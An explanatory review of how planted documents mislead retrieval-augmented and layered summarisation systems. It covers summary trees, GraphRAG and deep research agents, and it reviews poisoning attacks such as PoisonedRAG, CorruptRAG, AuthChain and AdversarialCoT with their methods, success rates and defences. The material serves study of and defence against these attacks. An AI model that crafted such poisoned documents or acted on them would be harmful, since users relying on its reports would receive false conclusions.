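# Robustness of hierarchical AI synthesis to planted or misleading documents

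## How layered synthesis works and what counts as a planted document

In layered synthesis, AI models summarise documents, merge the summaries, and repeat until one answer or report remains. Researchers have tried it on medical studies, parliamentary debates and whole books, and commercial research agents do something similar with web pages. The reader has usually read none of the sources, and in many designs neither has the model that wrote the final text. Someone who wants to steer the conclusion can therefore add a false or slanted document to the collection. If a model in an early layer accepts it, every later model works from that model's summary.

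### Why systems read in layers

The simplest reason to synthesize in layers is that a large collection of documents won't fit in a model's context window, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of one million. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave models research questions along with 1,000 documents, which totaled 6 to 11 million tokens. If documents in other collections are about as long, 10,000 of them would total 60 to 110 million tokens, enough to fill GPT-6 Astra's window roughly 65 to 120 times.

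Larger windows would help less than this arithmetic suggests, because models handle long inputs worse than short ones. In the same experiments, GPT-5, whose window held 272,000 tokens, could find a single phrase in a very long text. But it scored only 44 out of 100 on a 131,000-token task in which the answer depended on nearly every line, and close to zero on a much shorter task that required comparing pairs of entries. Condensing a collection is much closer to those two tasks than to finding a phrase. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but Anthropic still warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

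Models also skip things. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on debates from the European Parliament and found that one-pass summaries systematically dropped speeches from the middle. Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this, but summarising each speech separately and then merging the summaries reduced the problem significantly for every model. The same article reports earlier work in which layering helped with scientific publications but made results worse in every other domain tested. Cunningham, Cross and Greene suspect that layering works when the groups correspond to something real in the material, such as speeches or themes, and fails when a program cuts the text at arbitrary points.

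Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes less computation than reading everything because it fetches the few passages most relevant to a question and gives only those to the model. It works well when a handful of passages contain the answer. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) points out that RAG fails on questions about a collection as a whole, such as what its main themes are, because no single passage contains the answer.

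### Three designs

The simplest layered design is a tree of summaries. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes a version for books in which a program cuts the text into chunks of, say, 2,048 tokens, a model summarises each chunk, and further prompts merge the summaries. The usual alternative keeps one running summary and revises it chunk by chunk, so material from the first chunk has to survive every later revision, while material from the last chunk goes through only one. The tree can also follow the material's topics. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) sorted the studies behind medical reviews into categories and sub-categories, then had a model summarise the narrowest categories first and work up to the root. They tried this recursive version only on Mistral-7B, a small model that is now well out of date. Experts preferred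 its summaries in 58% of random pairings, compared with 36% for the same model's one-pass summaries. The inputs at the bottom of the tree were one-sentence claims that another model had written about each study, not the papers themselves.

One regular tree will serve as the running example. It has 10,000 documents and a fan-in of 10, the fan-in being the number of inputs that one node merges. A node is one model call that merges several inputs into one output, and the last node is the root. The first layer needs 1,000 nodes, each reading ten documents. The next layers need 100 and 10, and then comes the root:

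1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 nodes.

Four merges therefore lie between any document and the final answer, including the root's, though real trees are less regular. Ten documents of the length that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used would fill 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, which a current model can handle comfortably. A fan-in of 100 would cut the tree to 101 nodes and two merges per path, but each node in the first layer would then have to read up to about a million tokens, which the tree is meant to avoid.

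The second design builds an index before anyone asks a question. In GraphRAG, a system described by Edge and colleagues at Microsoft, a model reads the collection in chunks and extracts entities (people, companies, places), the relationships between them, and optionally factual claims about them. A program joins these into a graph, giving more weight to relationships that are mentioned repeatedly, and an algorithm divides the graph into nested communities of closely connected entities. The model then summarises the communities from the bottom up, using the summaries of smaller communities wherever the full material would not fit. When someone asks a question, the model writes a partial answer from each batch of community summaries and scores it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The system discards answers that score zero, sorts the rest by score, and merges as many as fit into a final answer.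 Each document is therefore broken into descriptions that merge with descriptions from other documents, and the result stays in the index for every later question.

The third design, a deep research agent, has no fixed collection. It plans sub-questions, searches in several rounds and writes a cited report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report writing, and notes that one session may include tens to hundreds of searches. In this design, unlike the tree or the index, what the agent has already read affects what it searches for next, so a document can influence which other documents the agent sees.

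These agents often read few pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) counted the distinct pages that three open-source agents retrieved per question: 28.4 for STORM, 12.5 for Co-STORM and 5.9 for OmniThink. Co-STORM then truncates what it retrieves to 1,000 words per turn of its internal discussion, and OmniThink keeps only the three most relevant chunks for each section of the report. A planted page is therefore one of a few dozen at most, compared with one of 10,000 in the tree.

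### Layered oversight

In layered oversight, the person or model at the root judges work from summaries or arguments and rarely sees a source document. In the running example, the root receives ten summaries, each covering 1,000 documents. If each summary is 1,000 words long, the root has an average of one word per document.

The judge could in principle go back and check the sources. One complete reading of the collection at GPT-6 Astra's list price, $10 per million input tokens, would cost roughly $600 to $1,100 in input alone, which is affordable for an important question. But the judge would then face the whole original task again, including the length problem that made the layers necessary. Spot checks are more realistic, but they require provenance, the record of which source documents a statement rests on, and a way to tell which statements need checking. In the recursive language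 models of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the root model starts with little more than the length of the text and a short opening stretch, and writes code to open any part of it or to send parts to other model calls. The root can reach every source but still has to pick which ones to open.

Human readers are in much the same position. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe that people who use search agents no longer check raw search results and rely on the agent's judgment. Luo and colleagues add that a research report contains dozens of citations and that a reader is unlikely to check any particular one.

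In debate, AI debaters argue for different answers and a judge decides. This could help here because a debater who gains from discrediting a planted claim might direct the judge to the one source worth opening.

### Four kinds of planted document

A planted document is one that someone placed or edited so that a system reading it will reach a false or slanted conclusion. The definition depends on intent, which the system cannot observe. An outdated or careless page may do the same damage, so Luo and colleagues put failures without any attacker at the bottom of their threat scale. We can therefore also learn about honest mistakes from experiments on planted documents, although an attacker can choose which mistake to cause.

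The first kind is a false assertion, where the document gives a wrong answer to a question that other sources answer correctly. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by adding one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the task, the truthful records and the search tool fixed. If the agent opens those records, the claim is contested, meaning that other documents the system reads contradict it.

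Claims about a fabricated study or entity, by contrast, are usually uncontested, so a system that looks for contradictions between documents will find none. In March 2026 a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and seeded the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. Nobody had published a page denying that Apollo-9 existed, because people don't write pages like that. In a mixed case, such as an invented trial of a real drug, nobody disputes that the trial exists, but real trials may contradict its result.

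Bi and colleagues' benchmark also presents the same fake brand and claim in three ways: as a bare assertion in something like a personal post, as part of a natural-looking guide or ranking, and with supporting ratings, certifications and reports. A weak result against the first version is little evidence of how a system would handle the third.

The third kind is true but selective. It might describe the three trials that found a benefit and leave out the seven that did not. Fewer measurements exist for this kind. The closest result Luo and colleagues report is from an experiment in which entirely true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average. Distraction is cruder than selection, so the figure gives only a rough idea of what a careful selective account could do.

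These three kinds are all content poisoning, which misleads through what the document asserts. The fourth, an embedded instruction, is prompt injection, in which the AI takes text in a document as an instruction. The distinction matters because many defences work by separating instructions from data, and Luo and colleagues note that such defences cannot help when the document contains only data. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack. They hid text in parts of a web page that a program extracts but a human visitor does not notice, and varied only the wording, which was either a command to the agent or evidence written in the third person. Across 13 models, the commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the pseudo-evidence in 2.4%. Both rates are low, perhaps largely because of where the text was hidden, but the models resisted claims less well than commands.

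### What attackers can do and what they know

Publishing a page is the weakest useful capability, since the attacker cannot control whether a search engine ranks it. Most research assumes this type of attacker, including 23 of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded. Only three of those studies consider attackers who edit an existing page, and two consider attackers who control search results, for example through advertising slots or a compromised search tool.

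Editing deserves more attention than three studies. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured how often the same page returns across differently worded questions on one topic. They call this the page's recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves it / all questions on the topic.

Each of the three agents had at least 10 of 11 topics in which it retrieved the same page of user-generated content, such as a Reddit thread, for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. A comment added to such a page gets the page's existing ranking.

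Control over search results gives an attacker even more power, and some experiments implicitly grant it. In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker can publish pages but cannot alter the ranking algorithm or authoritative domains. The study nevertheless assumes that the search engine returns at least one of those pages for the relevant queries, and its software replaces the first result, or the first three, in a list of ten. This is a sensible way to isolate how a model handles bad evidence, but it cannot measure how often a search would return that evidence.

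In a closed collection, such as a company archive, the corresponding capability is write access. Research on RAG poisoning generally assumes the attacker has it, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov consider unrealistic for curated stores. An attacker who does get a document into the tree's collection of 10,000 doesn't need it to rank highly, because the tree processes every document.

The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. Studies of RAG poisoning commonly assume that the attacker knows the question, and some assume access to the retriever's inner workings. An attacker facing a deep research agent usually knows only the topic, because the agent writes its own queries and keeps rewriting them. Luo and colleagues argue that success rates from different studies are not comparable unless each study states what its attacker knows and can do.

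Even careful studies can give the attacker more information than the attack is said to require. The attacker in the user-generated-content study does not need to know the user's question or the agent's queries. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose target pages from the agents' search logs, and the prompt that generated the planted text included 80% of the questions for each topic. Anyone can run an open-source agent and collect such logs. Against a closed commercial agent, the attacker would have to guess which pages to target from the agent's citations or from ordinary searches, and would probably choose somewhat worse targets.

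### Exposure and adoption

Two things have to happen for a planted document to succeed. Exposure is the event that the system reads the planted text. Adoption is the event that the final output endorses the planted claim as its own, beyond mentioning or citing it. If the system cannot adopt a claim it never read, then

P(adoption) = P(exposure) × P(adoption given exposure).

With exposure in 60% of runs and adoption in half of those, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. One of the measurements by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov comes out almost exactly there. After they added about 13 words to a single page, Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs, and the invented name appeared in about half of the resulting reports, or 30.7% of all reports. (They counted mentions, which are a looser criterion than adoption.)

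The assumption behind the formula is safe for an invented name, which no report would contain by accident. It is less safe for a false claim that a model might produce without the planted document, so experiments with such claims need control runs that leave the document out. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a control and found that 0% of reports endorsed the false conclusion without the misleading document, compared with an average of 54.7% with it.

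An overall rate of 0.3 could come from a system that reads the planted document in every run and adopts its claim in 30% of them, or from one that reads the document in only 30% of runs but adopts the claim whenever it does. Better source selection would help the second system but do almost nothing for the first. The tree of summaries always reads the document, so its exposure is 1 and any protection must come from the merges. The claim has to survive four merges, so the tree's adoption rate reflects their combined effect.

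Citation does not correspond exactly to either factor. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received one, but only about half of those reports named the planted entity. Counting citations as successes would therefore have roughly doubled the attack's apparent success rate among exposed runs. The altered page was still mostly genuine discussion, so a report could cite it for that material. A page may also influence a report that never cites it.

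This distinction is easily lost. The abstract of the same study gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the body it is the rate at which reports mention the planted entity when the agent received the altered text. The survey by Luo and colleagues repeats the figure as a citation rate over all reports. Comparing that figure with another study's overall adoption rate would mean comparing different events over different sets of runs.

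Studies also define exposure and adoption differently. Bi and colleagues count an agent as exposed once a fake brand appears in a search result from a planted page, even if the agent never opens the page. They count it as fooled if its final answer presents the brand favourably, even with a phrase as mild as "worth considering". They call this endorsement, which corresponds to adoption as defined above. They use "adoption" for an earlier moment, when the agent treats the brand as a candidate while still searching. Recording this moment is useful because an agent may take up a false claim, look for independent evidence and then drop the claim. Researchers who look only at final answers can't distinguish that agent from one that never took up the claim.

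A yes-or-no measure of adoption also misses partial shifts towards the attacker's aim. Chen and colleagues recorded whether each answer recommended the attacker's product and scored how far it moved towards the attacker's aim, from 0 to 1. In their most elaborate attack, which combined a fake authority with pages citing it, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still scored at least 0.3.

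## What one planted document does in a single retrieval step

Most of what researchers know about planted documents comes from RAG systems that retrieve only once before answering, which are much simpler than a tree of summaries. Attacks in these studies often succeed more than 80% of the time, even with one planted document, but the rate depends heavily on the test setup.

The part of a RAG system that fetches passages is the retriever. A typical one converts the question and every text in the database into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then scores each text T against the question Q:

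score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)).

Here f and g are the encoders that produce the embeddings, and Sim is a similarity measure such as the dot product. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores. In most of the experiments below k is 5, so a planted text has to rank among the top five of several million and then outweigh whatever else the model reads.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turns these two hurdles into conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must place the planted text among the top k results for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when the planted text is its only context. These correspond only roughly to exposure and to adoption given exposure, because in practice the model also receives other passages. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the attacker's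 answer on its own is probably also more likely to do so alongside other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, the retriever always fetched texts that only repeated the question, but these texts produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false claim were more persuasive, but the retriever missed about half of them. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever, so they copy the question into the text to make the two similar. In the white-box setting, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to improve the match.

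The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. Their databases held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, respectively. For each question, five planted texts supported one wrong answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

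These figures are historical, partly because PaLM 2 and the other models tested are obsolete. The design also matters. With five planted texts and k = 5, nearly everything the model read came from the attacker, so there was almost nothing to contradict the claim. A supplementary experiment is more useful here. In it, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, again with PaLM 2 and the black-box attack:

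| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text therefore worked about half the time when the model read it. That is a high rate for one passage in five, but far below 97%.

The scoring program also overstated the attack's success, because it counted any output that contained the attacker's answer. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that the false answer was true in an alternate universe and then gave the correct one, and the program recorded a success. When the researchers checked by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

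One defence, rewording the question before retrieval, lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, failed because the planted texts were fluent. Removing duplicates had no effect because a model had worded each planted text differently. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five helped more. The planted texts then made up only a tenth of the context, and the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

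### A text that dismisses its competitors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question is resource-intensive and easy to notice. To measure how much competition a planted text would face, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages retrieved from a clean database for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, it judged fewer than three relevant. A single planted text might therefore succeed if it gave the answering model a reason to discount one or two others.

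In their attack, CorruptRAG, the planted text supplies that reason by presenting the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. This exploits models' tendency to trust recent information, which is sensible because people use retrieval systems partly to get facts newer than the model's training data. One version of the text is a bare statement. In the other, a model rewrites that statement as more natural prose so that it can also affect related questions.

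The researchers used the same three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. With one planted text per question, the two versions succeeded in 84–98% of cases, compared with 52–83% for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one text. The retriever fetched both kinds of text almost every time, so the difference came from how the models responded to them.

They also tested four defences on Natural Questions. Rewording the question lowered CorruptRAG's success rate by only five or six points. Guarding the prompt against injected instructions had almost no effect on CorruptRAG, although it reduced the success of prompt injection from 78% to 63%. A model used as a detector caught 95% of the prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. It also flagged 20% of clean texts, so a flag was slight evidence that a text was clean rather than from CorruptRAG.

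Only the fourth defence, which added correct texts to the context, had much effect. It cut one-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80% in its bare version and from 95% to 81% in the rewritten one. This would be expected if PoisonedRAG depends on weak competition from other texts, while CorruptRAG gives the model a reason to ignore competing texts however many there are. Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer as well as the question.

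### Borrowed authority and linked evidence

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the reasons a single false document fails. Models are more likely to give answers that several passages repeat or that agree with what they learned in training. A single false document is even less likely to work on questions that link several facts, because a document that covers only part of the question may rank lower and seem less complete.

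Their attack, AuthChain, combines a self-contained chain of evidence that covers every element of the question with an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. They tested it on the same three datasets with three GPT models, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. Average success was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, compared with about 60%, 45% and 56% for one-text PoisonedRAG on the same models. Using only the evidence chain, or only the endorsement and date, did roughly 18 points worse than combining them.

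In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of authority. They chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, altered genuine documents to support wrong answers, and mixed in correct documents. GPT-4o gave the false answer in 17.9% of cases when half the documents were correct, and in 2.5% when three-quarters were. With signs of institutional authority added to the false documents, the rates rose to 55.5% and 46.1%. When correct documents outnumbered false ones three to one, GPT-4o thus almost always avoided the false answer if the false documents were plain, but did so only just over half the time if they appeared to have an institution's backing.

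True documents benefit from good presentation too. Rewriting correct documents as linked chains of evidence raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1% when they were set against an equal number of false ones. A defence that simply taught models to distrust well-organised evidence would therefore lose this benefit.

Chang and colleagues tested two defences. In InstructRAG, the model explains how the retrieved documents support an answer before giving it. AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge and tries to reconcile them. As the paper emphasises, AuthChain outperformed the competing attacks on average under both defences. But both also made AuthChain less successful. Averaged across the six models, its success rate fell to 46%, 39% and 41% on the three datasets with InstructRAG, and to 41%, 29% and 29% with AstuteRAG.

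Extra context also weakened the attack. Three rounds of related conversation before the question reduced the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, the rate fell from 74% to 54% and from 74% to 57%. The researchers suspect that the conversation contained support for the correct answer. They acknowledge that they did not test open-ended questions as a limitation of the study.

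### Imitating the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, observed that the model usually sets out the problem, goes through the evidence and then combines it. They wrote planted documents in that form, hoping that the model would adopt the ready-made reasoning. An attacking agent then injected each document, checked the result and revised the document up to three times. If the retriever had missed the document, the agent made it more relevant. If the model had read and rejected it, the agent identified the evidence the model had relied on and wrote a rebuttal.

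The targets were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, with 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. Overall success ranged from 52% to 80%. The paper splits this into the same two factors as before. For DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA, for instance, the retriever fetched 94% of the documents and the model followed 79.8% of those, which gives 75% overall. (One of the nine totals looks wrong: the table has 59% for GLM4.5 on MS MARCO, but its factors multiply to 52%.)

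It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the imitation. The first drafts already had the reasoning-like form and succeeded in only 21–47% of cases, so much of the final success came from revision. Song and colleagues did not revise any of the rival attacks in a comparable way. But an unrevised draft did slightly better than one-text PoisonedRAG, 56% to 51%, against a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The form may well help, but less than the headline comparison implies.

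In that small model, reasoning also seemed to protect more against commands than against false evidence. An attack that commanded the model to ignore its context succeeded 65% of the time against an ordinary small Qwen model, but only 32% of the time against the reasoning version. The success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG, which gives no commands, fell only from 58% to 51%. Chen, Ren and colleagues likewise found that search agents resisted commands better than false evidence.

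AdversarialCoT requires unusually good access. The attacker sees the model's answer, reasoning and list of retrieved documents, and can try again after each failure. The documents also transferred poorly between models. Success fell in 15 of 18 tests when the researchers tuned documents on one model and used them against another. They did not test any defences.

### Retriever, model and database together

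All these results depend on the surrounding system, and Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured how much. They ran every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two models:

2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations.

They then used regression to estimate the effect of each choice. Replacing Llama 4 Scout with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised attack success by about 17 percentage points, partly because Llama declined to answer more often. An embedding-based retriever lowered success by about 7 points compared with BM25, which matches keywords, and a graph-based retriever lowered it by about 14. The graph-based retriever follows links between documents and is not GraphRAG. Adding a second database lowered success by about 4 points,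 but poisoning both raised it by about 6. Chunk size and overlap had little effect.

The effects also depended on one another, with the strongest interaction between dataset and retriever. The graph-based retriever gave good protection on MS MARCO, but HotpotQA remained vulnerable under all three retrievers. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability arises from the retriever, the model and the knowledge base together. That conclusion probably carries over to other systems, but the exact coefficients may not, because the questions came from a selected set of 100 similar pairs across the two datasets.

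In Pereira and colleagues' tests, raising k, the number of texts retrieved, from 2 to 5 made the model about 9 percentage points more likely to see a poisoned passage. In PoisonedRAG, retrieving more texts helped against the attack. These findings are compatible because a model can see a planted passage without adopting its claim. PoisonedRAG's texts nearly always ranked at the top, so a larger k could only add competing texts. But a planted passage that ranks fourth is retrieved only if k is at least 4.

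The success of newer attacks varies in the same way. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) compares several single-document attacks, including CorruptRAG and AuthChain, and finds that their success varies substantially across retrievers and models. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also disguises its one document as an update, limits its conclusions to the configurations tested. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used one fluent document per question and reached a success rate of 57.5% on a reduced Natural Questions database and 54.8% on MS MARCO. Combining defences at the retriever and the model cut the success rate to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long to answer.

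Newer models are still vulnerable. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mixed false passages with harmless content and avoided copying the question, because copying it makes planted texts easier to filter out. On average, their attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither is its maker's strongest model, so these rates may overstate the risk with the strongest ones.

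### What these results assume

How far these findings can be applied to layered systems depends partly on what researchers have studied. Luo and colleagues searched security, language-processing and machine-learning venues, as well as preprints, for work on research and search agents from January 2023 to September 2026. They kept the 34 studies that had a threat model or security goal and reported empirical results, and coded each by type, stage, attacker capability, goal, target and test environment.

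Of the survey's 34 studies, 19 cover attacks on evidence integration, 17 on retrieval, 17 on report generation and only nine on planning, so the researchers ran their own planning experiment. Only five studies cover three or more of these stages. Nineteen studies used simulated or offline collections, and none poisoned a commercial deep research product from start to finish. Fourteen evaluated at least one defence. The survey leaves out pure RAG over closed databases, so it includes none of the four attacks described above. Its list of target systems, which runs from deep research agents to RAG pipelines, also has no category for trees of summaries.

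Luo and colleagues identify three assumptions of RAG poisoning that fail in deep research: the attacker knows the question, can probe the retriever, and faces only one round of retrieval. RAG poisoning also assumes that few passages compete with the planted one and that the output is a short answer, and both assumptions matter for layered synthesis.

These attacks are precise because the attacker knows the question. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions they were not written for. Rewording the target question does little to stop them, but a research agent's sub-questions can differ from the user's question in much more than wording. An attacker who knows only the topic has to write a broader text, which the agent is less likely to find. A synthesis tree processes the document regardless, but the attack still loses precision, because a text like CorruptRAG's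 has to identify the particular answer it dismisses.

Access to the retriever seems less important, at least for some attacks. With PaLM 2, white-box PoisonedRAG did no better than the black-box version on any of the three datasets. AdversarialCoT, by contrast, depends on seeing which documents the system retrieved. Even black-box attacks rely on a text ranking highly because it resembles the question. Commercial search engines rank pages on the open web, and a page that matches a question perfectly may still never appear, so an attacker there has more reason to edit a page that already ranks well.

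More rounds of retrieval can weaken a planted document's effect by bringing in evidence that dilutes it, but the document may also influence later searches and so gain support. When Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on a simple agent that could search repeatedly, the attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. That suggests dilution, but they had written the planted texts for the original questions and did not try to steer the agent's next query. Certified defences prove a limit on what a few poisoned passages can do, but their guarantee covers only one round of retrieval.

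A planted claim's success depends mainly on how many of the passages read with it contradict it, not on how many there are in total. CorruptRAG's success barely changed when the researchers raised the number of retrieved texts from five to 30, but it fell when they added correct ones. A tree of 10,000 documents might contain hundreds that contradict a planted claim, but a first-layer node with a fan-in of 10 reads only nine documents besides the planted one. A RAG retriever chooses passages for their relevance to the question. If a program groups the tree's documents arbitrarily, those nine may have nothing to do with the claim, and it passes through the first merge without being contradicted. Grouping by topic would bring the contradicting documents together earlier, but it would also put several planted documents on the same topic into one node.

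A model asked who composed a piece of music normally names one person, so an attack on a short answer either succeeds or fails. A summary or report can also attribute the claim to its source, describe a disagreement, or leave the matter out for lack of space. Success rates for short answers may therefore overstate how often a longer text would adopt a false claim, and they are little help in estimating how often it would mention one. In a tree, a mention can matter too, because the next node receives the summary without the passages that contradicted the claim.

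## How a false claim travels up through successive summaries

When a node merges its inputs, it can drop a claim, keep it with its source and hedges, or restate it as plain fact. Restating it as fact does the most damage, because the next node then has no sign that anyone doubted the claim.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims, each with its source and degree of certainty, mixed each claim with filler notes, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words. When the source and certainty followed the claim in brackets, the model dropped the claim 52% of the time, kept it with its qualification 21% of the time, and stated it as fact without the qualification 28% of the time. More than half of the surviving claims had lost their qualification. Putting the same information in labelled fields changed these figures to 45%, 44% and 11%. The limit of about three words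 per note is very tight, and the two formats differed little when the model had more room. A node that writes 1,000 words about ten documents has more room, but also far more material to summarize.

### Why the size of the collection protects so little

In the running example, a planted document is 1/10,000 of the collection but a tenth of its first node's input. If the claim gets into that node's summary, it reaches the second node in a summary that is again a tenth of the input, and so on up to the root. Most of the other documents never appear alongside the planted one and compete with it only through what their summaries retain.

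Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) argue in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* that a manipulative page in a list of search results is confined to its own entry, but in a merged summary it can influence the whole answer, whatever its rank.

A simple model shows how much depends on the merges. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a claim survives each merge with the same probability s, and that the merges are independent. The tree has four merges on every path, so

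P(claim appears in the root's answer) = s⁴.

The probability is about 0.06 for s = 0.5, 0.41 for s = 0.8 and 0.81 for s = 0.95. A collection ten times larger would add only one more merge, which would lower the probability for s = 0.8 from 0.41 to 0.33.

People who feel that 10,000 documents must offer safety are implicitly assuming a much lower value of s. If documents and summaries all have the same length, each node can keep about a tenth of what it reads. A node that chose its material at random would keep any particular claim with probability 0.1, so the claim would survive four merges with probability 0.1⁴, or 1/10,000. But people use summarisers to select what seems important, and an attacker can write a claim that seems important.

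Reaching the root's answer is also a weaker event than adoption, since the answer might attribute the claim to someone or reject it.

### What helps a claim survive

Relevance to the root question probably helps a false claim move up more than anything else. GraphRAG, for instance, uses helpfulness scores to select which partial answers reach the final one. An attacker who knows the question can write a document to fit it, and one who knows only the topic can still guess what people are likely to ask.

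The effect of novelty is harder to assess. A summariser can use one sentence to cover ten documents that make the same familiar point, which leaves space for a finding that appears only once. But repetition can make a point look important, so the summariser might omit a claim found in a single document. None of the experiments in this section separates these effects.

Precise figures can make a claim harder to absorb into a general statement, but models often omit such details when they summarize. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models whole novels, averaging about 101,000 tokens, and asked for summaries that answered specific questions. On questions of interpretation, the summaries included 76–90% of the relevant main themes, 43–54% of the supporting points and 11–27% of the fine details.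 The models were from the GPT-4o generation and read each book in one pass, so these rates may not apply to current models or to trees of summaries.

A precise figure should therefore most help a false claim survive when it is the headline finding, such as the size of a drug's effect. Hedges, sample sizes and the names of sources are usually minor details, so a summariser that behaves this way would tend to keep a planted finding and drop the information a reader needs to judge it.

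In the same experiments, models also recalled fine details from the middle of a book less often than those near the beginning or end, by up to 10 percentage points. In the European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, layering reduced the neglect of mid-debate speakers most when it included an extra step that merged the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately. This is fairer to honest speakers, but it would also make a planted document in the middle of a long prompt less likely to be overlooked.

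Layering did not make the summaries fair in other respects. They still represented speakers of languages with less online text less accurately, and the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. With Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, the political gap became measurable only after layering had reduced the effect of speaking order. The language gap is less certain, because it appeared even when the models worked from official English translations. Errors in those translations, or weaknesses in the multilingual similarity measure, may explain part of it. Nobody had planted anything in these debates, but the results show that how well a summary represents a text can depend on the text's language and politics as well as its content.

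Hsu and colleagues' test of medical summaries is the best evidence here that summarising in layers need not damage content. Experts checked the summaries against abstracts of the original papers and found that hierarchical organisation generally preserved factual accuracy and coverage. However, the trees were small, with 15 to 50 studies each and an average depth of 2.5 levels, and the researchers tested only ordinary studies.

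Their pairwise comparisons also suggest that a reader may prefer a recursive summary for its clarity even if it has lost relevant material. The recursive summaries won 62% of comparisons on clarity, against 30% for the same model's one-pass summaries, but only 27% on relevance to the topic, against 40%. Human-written review abstracts did best on relevance, at 58%, but won only 20% of comparisons on overall preference.

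### When a contradiction arrives too late

A contested claim should have a lower s than an uncontested one, but only at nodes where it meets a contradiction. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 documents contradict the planted claim and that a program assigns documents to nodes at random. The chance that at least one of them is among the other nine documents at the first node is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09.

The second node on the path covers 99 other documents, so the chance that at least one contradicts the claim rises to 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.63. But this node reads only summaries, so it sees the contradicting statement only if an earlier merge kept it. The first conflict the node can detect will therefore often be between a sentence in one summary and a sentence in another, and it can't compare the source documents.

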